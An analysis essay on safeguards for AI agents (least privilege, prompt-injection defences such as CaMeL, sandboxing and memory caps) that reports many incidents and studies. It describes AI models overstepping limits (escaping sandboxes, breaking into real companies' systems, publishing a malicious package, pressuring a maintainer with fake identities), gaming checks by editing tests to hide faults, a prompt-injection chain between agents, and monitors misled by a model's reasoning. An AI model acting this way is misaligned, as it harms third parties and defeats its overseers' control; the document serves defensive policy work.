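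Given the choice, many agents use more powerful tools than they need. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) built 544 scenarios with six tools each for *When Lower Privileges Suffice*. Any of the six could finish the task, but three had broader access or bypassed a safeguard. To change an employee's manager, for example, an agent could use the normal personnel form or write directly to the database. The ordinary tools sometimes returned a temporary error. Six of the 11 models used a powerful tool too early in more than 30% of scenarios, and the worst, Qwen3-8B, did so in 64.9%. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed below 10%. Failures made the problem worse. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in five scenarios, in 13 after one ordinary tool had failed, and in 35 after two had failed.

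That test used simulated scenarios and included none of today's leading models. One of its results is evidence against relying on general safety training. When Yang and colleagues trained a Qwen model to refuse harmful requests, its score for harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its unnecessary use of powerful tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training that targeted least privilege worked better, reducing unnecessary use by Qwen3-8B to 27%.

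In Yan's experiment, users who wrote their own standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved each action. Most of their rules were "ask" rules, which left the decision for later. The 16 "never" rules stopped 31 actions, and the ten "allow" rules let 15 through. The rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but did not reliably save time once Yan included the time spent writing them. Yan recruited extra people for the rules group after the initial random assignment, so the comparison is not fully randomised.

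### Rights that widen and narrow during a task

Parkinson and colleagues propose "elastic" least privilege. The agent starts with a small baseline of rights and can borrow more, up to a limit set by its owner. Borrowed rights expire and have a per-minute price. The agent sees the price of each option before it chooses. A separate program issues and withdraws the rights, so the scheme doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation.

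The cost per minute is s × Σ(h × w), summed over all the borrowed rights. The weight w is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration, which includes deciding who else has access. The factor h starts at 1 and rises with repeated requests. The multiplier s rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination, which in the main example is untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send information out or change things outside. If φ is the share of that combination already present, then s = 1/(1 − φ). So s is 1.5 when one of the three elements is present and 3 when two are, and the issuing program always refuses the third.

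Suppose the agent must fix a failing build in a public project. It has already read public issues, which are untrusted input, so reading the code uses 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute. Write access would let it publish, which adds another element of the combination, so reading and writing together would use 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute. In a simulation, an agent that read first, borrowed write access for six minutes and then returned both rights used 93 units, including a few extra units for its second request. Borrowing both rights for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240.

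The simulation also includes the GitHub attack. The compromised agent borrows access to one private repository a minute and gets access to eight before its budget is too low for a ninth. When it tries to publish through a pull request, the issuing program refuses because the session has already combined untrusted input with private data. When the budget later runs out, the issuing program withdraws read access to all eight repositories. It also refuses a second attempt to publish, since the agent may still have the code in its context. The ban on combining untrusted input with private data therefore prevents the leak. The budget alone would not, because it only limits how much the agent can read, and a leak can take seconds.

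Parkinson and colleagues chose the numbers as illustrations and ran no benchmark, so nobody has measured how well the scheme protects or how many fewer tasks agents complete under it. They acknowledge that the ban would block some legitimate work, such as moving private code into a public project, unless the owner approved an exception. The guarantees also fail if the agent can reach a credential that the issuing program doesn't control.

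In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) later reran the 544 scenarios on eight models, adding an unenforced label such as "administer, cost 8/10" to each tool's description. The labels reduced premature use of powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, but agents often tried each of the three ordinary tools once and then used a powerful one. Results were better when the prompt also told the agent to prefer the least powerful tool. With both the labels and this instruction, the largest Qwen model finished 51.1% of tasks without a powerful tool, up from 18.8%, but its overall completion rate fell from 96.0% to 90.4%. Completion could fall much further on smaller models. On Llama-3.1-8B, the labels alone cut it from 82.0% to 45.2%, largely because the model began calling tools that didn't exist.

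### CaMeL: separating instructions from data

Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced CaMeL in 2025 as a defence against prompt injection. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with an agent that has to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and send him a message about a meeting. CaMeL uses two models. The privileged model receives the user's request but none of the chat, and writes a short program to read the channel, extract Bob's address and send the message. The quarantined model reads the chat and returns an address but has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line and makes the tool calls.

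An instruction hidden in the chat can't add a step, because the model that writes the steps never reads the chat. It might still cause the quarantined model to return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The interpreter therefore tags every value with its source and who may read it, and checks the tags against a policy before each tool call. A policy could block sending anything to an address from an untrusted source, but this would also block Bob's real address, which came from the same chat, so the protection directly causes some of the lost work.

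*CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) measured the loss on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in email, chat, banking and travel that can be run with or without planted instructions. The paper tested 15 models that anyone can download, 13 of them small. The table compares CaMeL, Progent and the paper's own system, also called CapLite. In Progent, the agent's own model writes a list of permitted tool calls for each request. Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes, so their number indicates the running cost.

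| Defence | Tasks completed (no attack) | Attacks that succeeded | Tokens per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 59.4% | 16.7% | 28,000 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 4.9% | 63,400 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 0.1% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 0% | 17,100 |

CaMeL stopped all but 20 of 13,935 attacks, but the models completed less than half as many tasks with it, often because small models couldn't write a program that ran. One small model failed to do so in 68% of attempts. *ToolFence* (2026) also reports that CaMeL was significantly slower than lightweight defences.

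CaMeL reduces task completion less for stronger models. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested five models on a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks in which one agent delegates to others. CaMeL lowered completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. On a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, it reduced the attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Nearly all of that improvement came from older models. Without CaMeL, only 1.5% of the attacks worked on Fable 5 and none on GPT-5.5, though the researchers note that stronger attacks have beaten every frontier model in large-scale tests. They ran CaMeL without any policies on the tags, so a stricter version might block more legitimate work.

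Progent completes more tasks than CaMeL but lets more attacks through. With Progent, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 3.0% on the smallest Qwen3 model to 14.2% on the largest. Larger models were more likely to follow planted instructions, and the policies they wrote for Progent didn't make up for this. CapLite instead uses fixed rules to derive its policy from the tools' descriptions, and lets the agent change something only if the user's request stated the recipient, amount or destination. The comparison comes from CapLite's designers, but it gives a good reason not to let an agent's own model write the policy that binds it.

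CaMeL's guarantee can also fail when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a team of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack, a workplace chat service. The first agent fetched the data from an applicant database that contained a planted instruction. The coordinating agent then pasted a summary of the data, including the instruction, into its request to a third agent. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. The researchers closed this gap by making agents pass instructions and data separately, which lowered the task completion rate by another 3.2 percentage points on average.

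### What a binding rule could require

Lawyers distinguish rules, which define a breach in advance, from standards, which leave that to someone's judgement. "Agents shall have only the minimum necessary rights" is a standard, because an inspector would have to decide what each task needed. As Zhou and Zhang's example shows, that depends on which plan the agent should have chosen. A literal reading would also put nearly everyone in breach. Parkinson and colleagues cite a finding that 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more rights than they needed.

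One possible rule is that no agent may have standing administrator credentials, meaning credentials that stay valid whether or not a task needs them. An inspector could ask for a list of every credential, what it allows and when it expires. Developers can already comply in many cases. For example, GitHub can issue tokens that expire after an hour and work only in named repositories.

Even this rule needs careful drafting. In the labelling experiment, an independent rater and the researchers each labelled 150 tools "read", "write" or "administer". They disagreed on 27, and in 20 of those cases the researchers chose "write" and the rater chose "administer". A commitment should therefore list the forbidden rights by name. It should also tie each credential to a task, because otherwise a developer could renew a one-hour administrator token all day and still comply.

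Neither wording reliably stops the GitHub attack. Suppose the agent has three temporary rights: to read public issues, to read private code and to open a pull request on a public project. None is an administrator right or a standing right, so the rule allows all three and the private code leaks. The standard does better if the user asked only for a summary of the issues, since that task doesn't require the private code. But if the user wants to move a private fix into the public project in response to an issue, the task requires all three rights, so the standard allows the same combination that the attacker needs.

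A rule about combinations would cover both situations. It could forbid any task from combining untrusted input, private data and an outward channel unless a person approves the specific transfer. An inspector could check this against the gate's logs if the labels are right, but labeling accurately is difficult to automate. When Yan used a language model to sort tools by their consequences and simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action, the rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have blocked.

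The rule would also have to count everything that happens within a task, whichever agent does it. Otherwise, one agent could read the private code and another could publish it. Zhou and Zhang describe the same problem with purchases. A user authorises one purchase, the agent delegates it to two others with a limit of one item each, and together they buy two. They propose a shared record in which an agent must reserve part of the limit before it acts.

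The approved terms must also reach the program that carries out the action. In another of Zhou and Zhang's examples, a user lets an agent send one summary to Alice, but the system issues a credential that allows sending mail without specifying the message or recipient. The mail service checks the credential correctly and would deliver the summary to anyone. For the private fix, the approval should therefore specify the exact code and the project it may go to, and the gate should refuse anything else.

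## Sandboxing

A permission gate checks only the requests that reach it. Once it has approved a script, the script can do anything the computer it runs on allows, including things that weren't foreseen at approval. A sandbox limits what running code can reach. In Jing's tests, adding one stopped most of the disguised commands that had got past the other controls.

### What a sandbox isolates

Besides files and the network, a sandbox usually restricts an agent's access to processes (running programs) and credentials. In the branch clean-up, the agent couldn't read another program's memory or shut it down. The access token would stay outside the sandbox, where a helper program would attach it to each request without showing it to the agent.

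Some sandboxes separate the agent from the machine more thoroughly than others. A container shares the core of the operating system with the machine it runs on, so a flaw in that core can expose everything else there. A virtual machine has its own operating system, which leaves fewer shared parts to attack. The network connection deserves the most attention, because it determines how far a mistake can spread. An agent that finds a stray password in a file can do little with it offline, but with network access it may be able to break into someone else's system.

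A sandbox can fail through an escape or a misconfiguration. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) defines an escape as a model exploiting a flaw in the sandbox to reach systems that should be out of bounds. A misconfiguration is a mistake in setting up the environment that leaves a way out. Escapes call for stronger isolation software, whereas someone has to check the settings to catch misconfigurations. Both kinds of failure occurred in 2026, as did cases in which testers deliberately connected an agent to the internet, so there was no network barrier to fail.

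### OpenAI's escapes

OpenAI described a minor sandbox escape in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The company had built a model to work alone for very long periods and was testing it on a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, but it followed the benchmark's instructions, which ask for results on GitHub. The sandbox should have blocked the upload, and earlier models had given up at that point, but after an hour this model found a weakness and published its work.

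The harm was slight, but OpenAI couldn't undo it. The company quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method, and six later record-breaking entries cite it. OpenAI paused internal access to the model, added monitoring of whole sessions instead of single actions, and then restored limited access.

The Hugging Face incident in July was much more serious. OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal model. According to OpenAI's technical report, the tests ran in a sandbox separate from the internet and the company's internal infrastructure, with certain safeguards switched off to measure the models' full capabilities. The agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in an internal service to reach the internet, then broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, and into parts of OpenAI's own research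 infrastructure. OpenAI attributes this to the agents' attempts to solve the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also got into a Modal Labs customer's environment and a user's account at a service that OpenAI did not name.

OpenAI did not know about the flaw, but it had some warning that the agents were misusing the service. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts that agents began using the service to communicate with one another in May, and that their message board reappeared after a wipe. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. In early July, the agents compromised the service and caused an outage. The escape also exposed a design error, since the supposedly isolated agents all had access to a service they could misuse.

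### Claude in an open environment

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. All three involved environments run by Irregular, an outside testing company. Anthropic had told the models in its prompts that there was no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* carries a correction noting that, by Anthropic's account, the models did not "escape".

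Each model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into a fictional organisation's machine and retrieve hidden information. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It took credentials, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to enter the company's database. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application, then stopped when it concluded the target was real.

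In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after it was unable to abort its task. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no other case of similar severity. In a comparable incident, a Meta model hacked an outside system after an independent testing company misconfigured the environment, according to a news report posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026).

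Anthropic first said that its models had attacked real systems because they mistook them for part of the simulation. In a later assessment, it withdrew that explanation as too strong. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from points midway through the incident and added clearer signs that the systems were real. The model became more likely to mention possible harm but attacked anyway, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning and recklessness.

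The revision matters more for judging the model than for judging the sandbox, because a closed network would have stopped the model whether it was confused or reckless. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated from the internet as intended.

### Internet access on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave agents internet access and switched off filters against cyber misuse. Lagonsin (2026), in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*, reports that the test covered seven models. The institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times. According to its statement, quoted in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried*, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in ten of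 those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions.

In the worst case, agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer into accepting it (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*). The AI Security Institute said in October that no harm had resulted.

This test examined how models behave when the network is open, so it doesn't count as a sandbox failure, but it is relevant to the case for sandboxes. In 112 of the 122 runs, the agents did nothing of the kind, which is encouraging, but a barrier would need to be far more reliable. The results also differed sharply between models. When Anthropic recreated parts of its own incidents in simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude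 Mythos 5.1, misbehaved about 30% of the time.

### OpenAI's pauses and offline training

Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set out new rules, which the company said had caused great expense and delay:

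- Any work that runs code written by a model, or other untrusted code, needs a stronger sandbox. So does software that an attacker could compromise through a model's output.
- Higher-risk work is cut off from the internet in such a way that one compromised component does not, by itself, open a path to the internet or to other internal networks.
- OpenAI removes shared services that might be vulnerable, reduces standing access rights and is developing automated attacks to test the boundaries continuously.

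The strictest rules applied to work involving cyber models or Astra, a model then in development. For two weeks, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer.

On 20 September, an internal research model found a gap in the network filtering of a restricted training environment and escaped. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch also failed. OpenAI paused training again, this time until 1 October. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the upgrades OpenAI had made since July had proved insufficient.

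In October, OpenAI said it would no longer allow frontier models any internet access during training, according to *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026). This is a bigger change than another round of repairs to a filter. A filter needs rules to separate permitted traffic from forbidden traffic, and any of those rules could be wrong. An environment with no route to the internet needs far fewer of them.

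OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company tested its offline environment by having its strongest models attack it. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and ways to communicate between tasks that should have been isolated from one another. OpenAI resumed frontier training with stronger defences.

By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* presented sandboxed research as the first of three stages, followed by internal use and then public release. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026), work now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, and a separate mechanism can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. An automatic stop had already failed in September, so the value of these mechanisms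 depends on how often OpenAI tests them.

### Anthropic's layers and its conditions for evaluators

Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It stopped all cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day its review began, and restarted them with more layers in place. A classifier now monitors for models that probe their surroundings aggressively, try to escape or are unexpectedly online. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its riskiest internal tests to stronger isolation, and has its unreleased models try to break out so it can fix the weaknesses they find. It paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks, and some of the training environments were still closed at the end of August.

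In recent internal evaluations that used its own sandbox software, Anthropic found no escapes to outside systems, but it did find various misconfigurations that models had used.

Because the July incidents happened on a partner's systems, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

1. The test runs in a hardened sandbox with no internet access by default. The only outside connection is to the model itself, and the keys for that connection stay outside the sandbox.
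2. The evaluator verifies this configuration before every evaluation.
3. The model under test looks for weaknesses in the sandbox and then tries to escape, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. It has instructions to stop and report if it succeeds.
4. The evaluator confirms that the exercise has a solution, since agents often look elsewhere when a target is offline or a task is impossible.
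5. The prompt states which targets and actions are allowed.
6. A monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model goes outside the permitted scope, the monitor ends the exercise and alerts a person.

As part of the fifth practice, Anthropic wants evaluators to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if someone leaves the network open by mistake. The statement would then be false, and the model would have a reason to treat real systems as fake.

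If an evaluation needs the internet, Anthropic works with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes out of bounds. In October, Anthropic went further and ended live web access for its internal evaluations. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around websites' restrictions during tests and internal use.

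The extra layers vary in reliability. Anthropic found that its live monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in the incidents, and that the classifiers in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of the three main incidents. But a new set of monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the event, missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's insistence that everything was simulated misled them too. Auto mode's reviewer avoids this weakness because it never sees the agent's own prose.

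### A tested standard

A promise to "use a sandbox" would have prevented very little of this. OpenAI had a sandbox in July and a restricted environment in September, and Anthropic thought its partner's environments were closed. All of them could have signed such a promise in good faith and believed throughout that they were keeping it.

The promise is weak because a sandbox can become less secure without anyone intending it. An engineer can connect a new service, a contractor can misread a request, or someone can run a stronger model in the sandbox. In the benchmark case, the sandbox had been good enough for every earlier model. A test result is therefore evidence only about the configuration tested and the models that attacked it.

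A more useful commitment could read: "Before a model runs code in an environment, the developer confirms from inside the environment that only the listed addresses are reachable. The developer's most capable model then tries to escape for at least as long as the longest planned run. The developer repeats both checks whenever the environment changes or a more capable model becomes available. If any model escapes, all runs in that environment stop until the repaired environment passes both checks. The same conditions apply to contractors."

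Anthropic or OpenAI already does most of this. Anthropic asks for a configuration check before every evaluation, and OpenAI uses its strongest models as attackers. The wording makes a breach easy to recognise, because an inspector could look for an unlisted address, a missing test or a run that continued after a failure. The clause about contractors is essential because all four Claude incidents and the Meta incident happened in environments that outside testing companies had set up. A commitment limited to the developer's own machines would have covered none of them.

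The length of the test matters too. The model in the benchmark case needed an hour to find a weakness, so a ten-minute test would probably have missed it. The runs in the Claude incidents lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours.

Even a long test can't prove that a sandbox has no holes. It also relies on the attacking model to do its best and report what it finds. A model that wanted to escape later would have a reason to hide a weakness, so a developer might have to use several different models, including another company's, as well as human experts.

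OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The aim is a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power, although OpenAI calls this an aspiration and expects its guidelines to change. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also argues that governments should require developers to secure the systems they control. A legal duty to "secure" a system would have the same weakness as a promise to "use a sandbox" unless the law also specified a test.

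### Whether models will outgrow sandboxes

Some critics, including the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, think better testing only delays the problem. Responding to OpenAI's July disclosure in his newsletter, thezvi, he argued that monitoring models and catching their escape attempts is no solution in the medium or long term. He thinks learning from failures can work if a company finds the underlying problem, but a company that patches one marginal issue after another is sitting on a time bomb.

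Recent models give this argument some force. *Path to Astra* explains that OpenAI concluded in September that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A sandbox relies on software of the same general kind to contain an agent. OpenAI's attack tests then showed that its strongest models could escape virtual machines that its engineers had already hardened.

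The usual reply is that most of the 2026 failures were ordinary mistakes.

| Incident | Intended internet access | What went wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude models, four incidents | None | The environment was open by mistake |
| Meta model | None | The environment was open by mistake |
| OpenAI model, public benchmark | Blocked | The model exploited a weakness in the sandbox |
| OpenAI models, Hugging Face | None | The models exploited an unknown flaw in a shared service |
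| OpenAI model, 20 September | Restricted | The model found a gap in the filtering |
| UK AI Security Institute test | Full | There was no network barrier |

In five of the eight incidents where a barrier existed or was intended, the agents did not need to escape. The September incident came from a gap that a better check might have revealed, and the Hugging Face incident depended on a shared service that OpenAI could have kept out of the agents' reach. On this evidence, developers could have avoided most of the harm with measures security engineers already knew.

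But the count is a better guide to 2026 than to later years. Models will use misconfigurations before they need to break through the sandbox itself, so misconfigurations will cause most failures for as long as developers keep making them. Once developers fix the simple errors, a larger share of the remaining failures will be escapes. The distinction between misconfigurations and escapes also becomes less useful as models improve. A gap in a filter is a configuration error, but if only a very capable and persistent model can find it, the developer needs much the same defences as against an escape.

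Layers help if they fail independently. Suppose a virtual machine and a network barrier each stop 90% of serious attempts. Together they would let 1% through if their failures were unrelated, but up to 10% if the same mistake disabled both. The technical report on the Hugging Face incident calls for independent controls. Removing the internet connection adds another layer, because a model that escapes its virtual machine still has to find a route to the outside.

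That measure suits training and internal tests better than products. A customer's agent often has to send email, read websites or change code on a server, and each of those tasks needs a connection. A sandbox can restrict such an agent to a short list of destinations, but the gate and the access token have to limit what it does there.

Developers may be able to keep sandboxes strong enough to contain their models for some time, since they can use the same models to find and fix weaknesses first. Nobody has shown that they can do so indefinitely. If a new model escapes the best sandbox its developer can build, a commitment should therefore prohibit the developer from running that model with tools until the developer has a better sandbox.

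## Bounded memory

A memory cap, unlike a sandbox, restricts what an agent can pass on to later runs. Anyone drafting one has to specify which memory it covers, because people use "memory" for four different things.

### Four kinds of memory

The **context window** is the text a model can process at once, including the user's request, the conversation so far and the results of tool calls. This text is lost when the session ends unless something saves it. The window's size used to limit the length of a conversation. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), the Claude app began summarising earlier messages on 24 November 2025 when a chat approaches the limit, so most chats can now continue indefinitely.

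**Notes** are files that an agent writes for later sessions. Anthropic released a tool for keeping them in September 2025, and *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the tool as useful for long-running tasks.

**Product memory** is a record that a company keeps about a user, compiled from the user's chats and sometimes their files and email.

**Learning in the weights** changes the numbers that training sets inside the model, so it leaves no separate file that someone could open or delete. DeChant (2025) notes in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* that techniques for removing information from a model's weights are unreliable, and that information that seemed gone has sometimes proved recoverable.

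A harness can cap notes and product memory by deleting them or not loading them. It can cap the context window by ending the session, which matters if an agent runs for weeks in one session. It can't cap learning in the weights, because training happens outside it, so a commitment would have to restrict what the developer trains on. *Artificial Id* (2026) points to research on continual post-training, in which a model keeps learning during a long deployment, and on how the model's alignment can degrade as it adapts. The memory features that OpenAI and Anthropic document for their current products use stored text and past chats instead.

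### The case for forgetting

An agent that starts every session with no memory of earlier ones can't easily pursue a plan that takes several sessions. DeChant, a computer scientist at Columbia University, focuses on episodic memory, the memory of events the agent took part in. To keep up a complicated deception, an agent has to track what it has done and what it has told people. If it remembered past sessions, it could also learn when safety audits happen and what they cover, and use that to evade them.

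As evidence, DeChant cites an experiment in which GPT-4 faced pressure to act illegally in a simulation. It strategically deceived people about three times as often when it had a scratchpad for its reasoning. But the scratchpad held no records of earlier sessions, so this is weak evidence about memory across sessions.

Forgetting also limits how long an attack or a mistake lasts. *MemHarmBench* (2026), a test of agents with persistent memory, covers the risk that an agent saves an outsider's instruction as a rule and applies it in a later session, after the original text is gone. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how, even without an attacker, repeated summarising makes stored knowledge less accurate and an agent can turn a convoluted workaround into a habit.

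The third benefit is that investigators can examine each run alone. They need only the agent's model, instructions and inputs to reconstruct what happened, whereas for an agent with memory they also need the earlier sessions that shaped its notes. Memory also makes testing before release less informative, because developers test the agent with an empty memory and nobody can know in advance which notes it will collect over months of use by customers.

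DeChant doesn't conclude that agents should forget everything. An agent that remembers its actions can report on them, which helps people supervise work they can't watch. (A log that the agent can't read would provide much of the same benefit.) An agent's own history is also the easiest information to keep from it, since it can't look that history up on the internet. DeChant therefore proposes four principles for designing memory safely:

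1. People can interpret the memories.
2. Users can add and delete them.
3. The memories are separate enough from the rest of the system that users can detach them.
4. The agent can't edit them.

Current products depart most clearly from the ban on editing, because the agent usually writes and updates its own memory.

### How harmless notes change an agent

*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) measured how an agent's own notes affect its later behaviour. Claude models carried out minor coding chores, such as deleting an out-of-date to-do file. When a model asked for confirmation, the user objected with a phrase such as "you don't need to keep asking me", and the model wrote a note. The researchers then loaded that note into a new session with a simulated high-stakes task, where the agent should have asked the user or run a check before acting.

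Without a note, the two main models acted unsafely in less than 1% of runs. With a note, Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely in 66% to 81% of runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 35% to 58%, depending on the type of task. The chores all involved code, but the notes were just as harmful in everyday tasks.

Part of the problem was that the models wrote down more than the user had said. Of 599 notes rated, 93% were broader than the original instruction. In one, a model wrote that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". Accurate records also caused trouble. When the researchers loaded the full transcript of the chore instead of a note, the same two models acted unsafely in 10% to 60% of runs, so checking every note for accuracy would not be enough to keep a user safe.

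In another experiment, agents correctly updated out-of-date software tests and kept notes on how they did it. They then faced cases where the test was right and the software was broken. In one case, a permission check gave administrator rights to an unknown role. Agents with notes from ten earlier sessions changed the test to hide this fault in 33 of 60 runs, while agents without memory did so in none of 15.

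On a benchmark of impossible coding tasks, the same kind of notes raised Claude Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74%. The rate for Claude Fable 5, the strongest model tested, rose only from 18% to 19%. Better models may therefore solve part of the problem, but the weaker Sonnet 4.6's rate rose by only four percentage points, far less than Opus 4.8's.

Capping the amount of memory would not have helped much, because Sonnet 4.6 was already hiding faults in 52% of runs after a single session of test repairs.

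Liang and colleagues designed their scenarios to reveal harm, and nearly all the models came from one company, so the percentages don't estimate how often this happens in ordinary use. The experiments also let the model decide whether to ask, so they are not evidence against confirmation that the harness requires.

### From saved notes to memory by default

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all expanded memory since 2024. The main steps, as dated in OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), Anthropic's release notes, Google's *Release Notes* (2026) and the companies' other announcements, were:

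| Date | Product | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 13 February 2024 | ChatGPT | A small share of users test saved memories |
| 5 September 2024 | ChatGPT | Free users and most paid plans get memory |
| 10 April 2025 | ChatGPT | Memory draws on all past chats, for paying users first |
| 13 August 2025 | Gemini | The app starts learning from past chats, by default |
| 11 September 2025 | Claude | Team and Enterprise plans get optional memory |
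| 23 October 2025 | Claude | Memory reaches the Max plan, then Pro |
| 20 January 2026 | Gemini | Users can connect Gmail, Photos and other Google apps |
| 2 March 2026 | Claude | Free users get memory |
| 26 March 2026 | Gemini | Users can import memories from rival apps |
| June 2026 | ChatGPT | A stronger background process compiles memory from chats |
| 10 July 2026 | Claude | Memory updates during a chat instead of once a day |
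| 25 August 2026 | Claude | Chat and Cowork, an agent for office tasks, share one memory |

At first, ChatGPT mostly saved a memory when the user gave a strong cue, such as asking it to remember a trip. It now also reviews past chats in the background. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes this as a way to keep memories current. After a trip, for example, ChatGPT changes "you're going to Singapore" to "you went to Singapore".

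The defaults have moved in the same direction. Google's *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features* announced past-chat memory as on by default. Anthropic was more cautious at first, and its *Bringing memory to teams at work* acknowledged "new safety considerations" and promised further testing before a wider release. Free users got the feature less than six months later, when ChatGPT already offered memory on its free plan. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Tries to Win Users From ChatGPT With Memory Feature* (2026) links the free release to Anthropic's effort to keep a surge of new customers.

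In August 2026, members of organisations that used Claude still had to turn memory on themselves, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. For most organisations created since 31 October, memory is on by default.

Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that users can also read, edit and delete each memory entry, or turn memory off for a single chat. If an organisation sets its own retention period for chats, old memory entries can expire too. TestingCatalog's *Anthropic launches Memory in Claude Agents for enterprise* reports that Anthropic's memory system for businesses that build their own agents logs every change and lets them reverse it.

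But deleting memories can take more steps than users might expect. If a user deletes a Claude chat, the memory entries that came from it remain. Existing entries also remain when an organisation switches memory off, and its members can't see or delete them until someone switches it back on. In ChatGPT, a user who wants to remove a fact may have to delete the saved memory, the original chat and any files that contain it, and disconnect apps such as Gmail. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* also warns that the summary users see doesn't include everything ChatGPT remembers.

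### What memory adds

Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* reports scores from OpenAI's internal tests comparing the 2025 and 2026 memory systems. The scores give some idea of what a cap on memory would take away.

| Test | 2025 system | 2026 system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recalling facts from earlier chats | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Following the user's preferences | 55.3% | 71.3% |
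| Staying accurate as time passes | 52.2% | 75.1% |

A rule that forced OpenAI back to the 2025 system would therefore lower scores on these tests by about 15 to 23 percentage points. A ban on stored memory would presumably lower them further, since a model can't recall a fact from an earlier chat it can't access.

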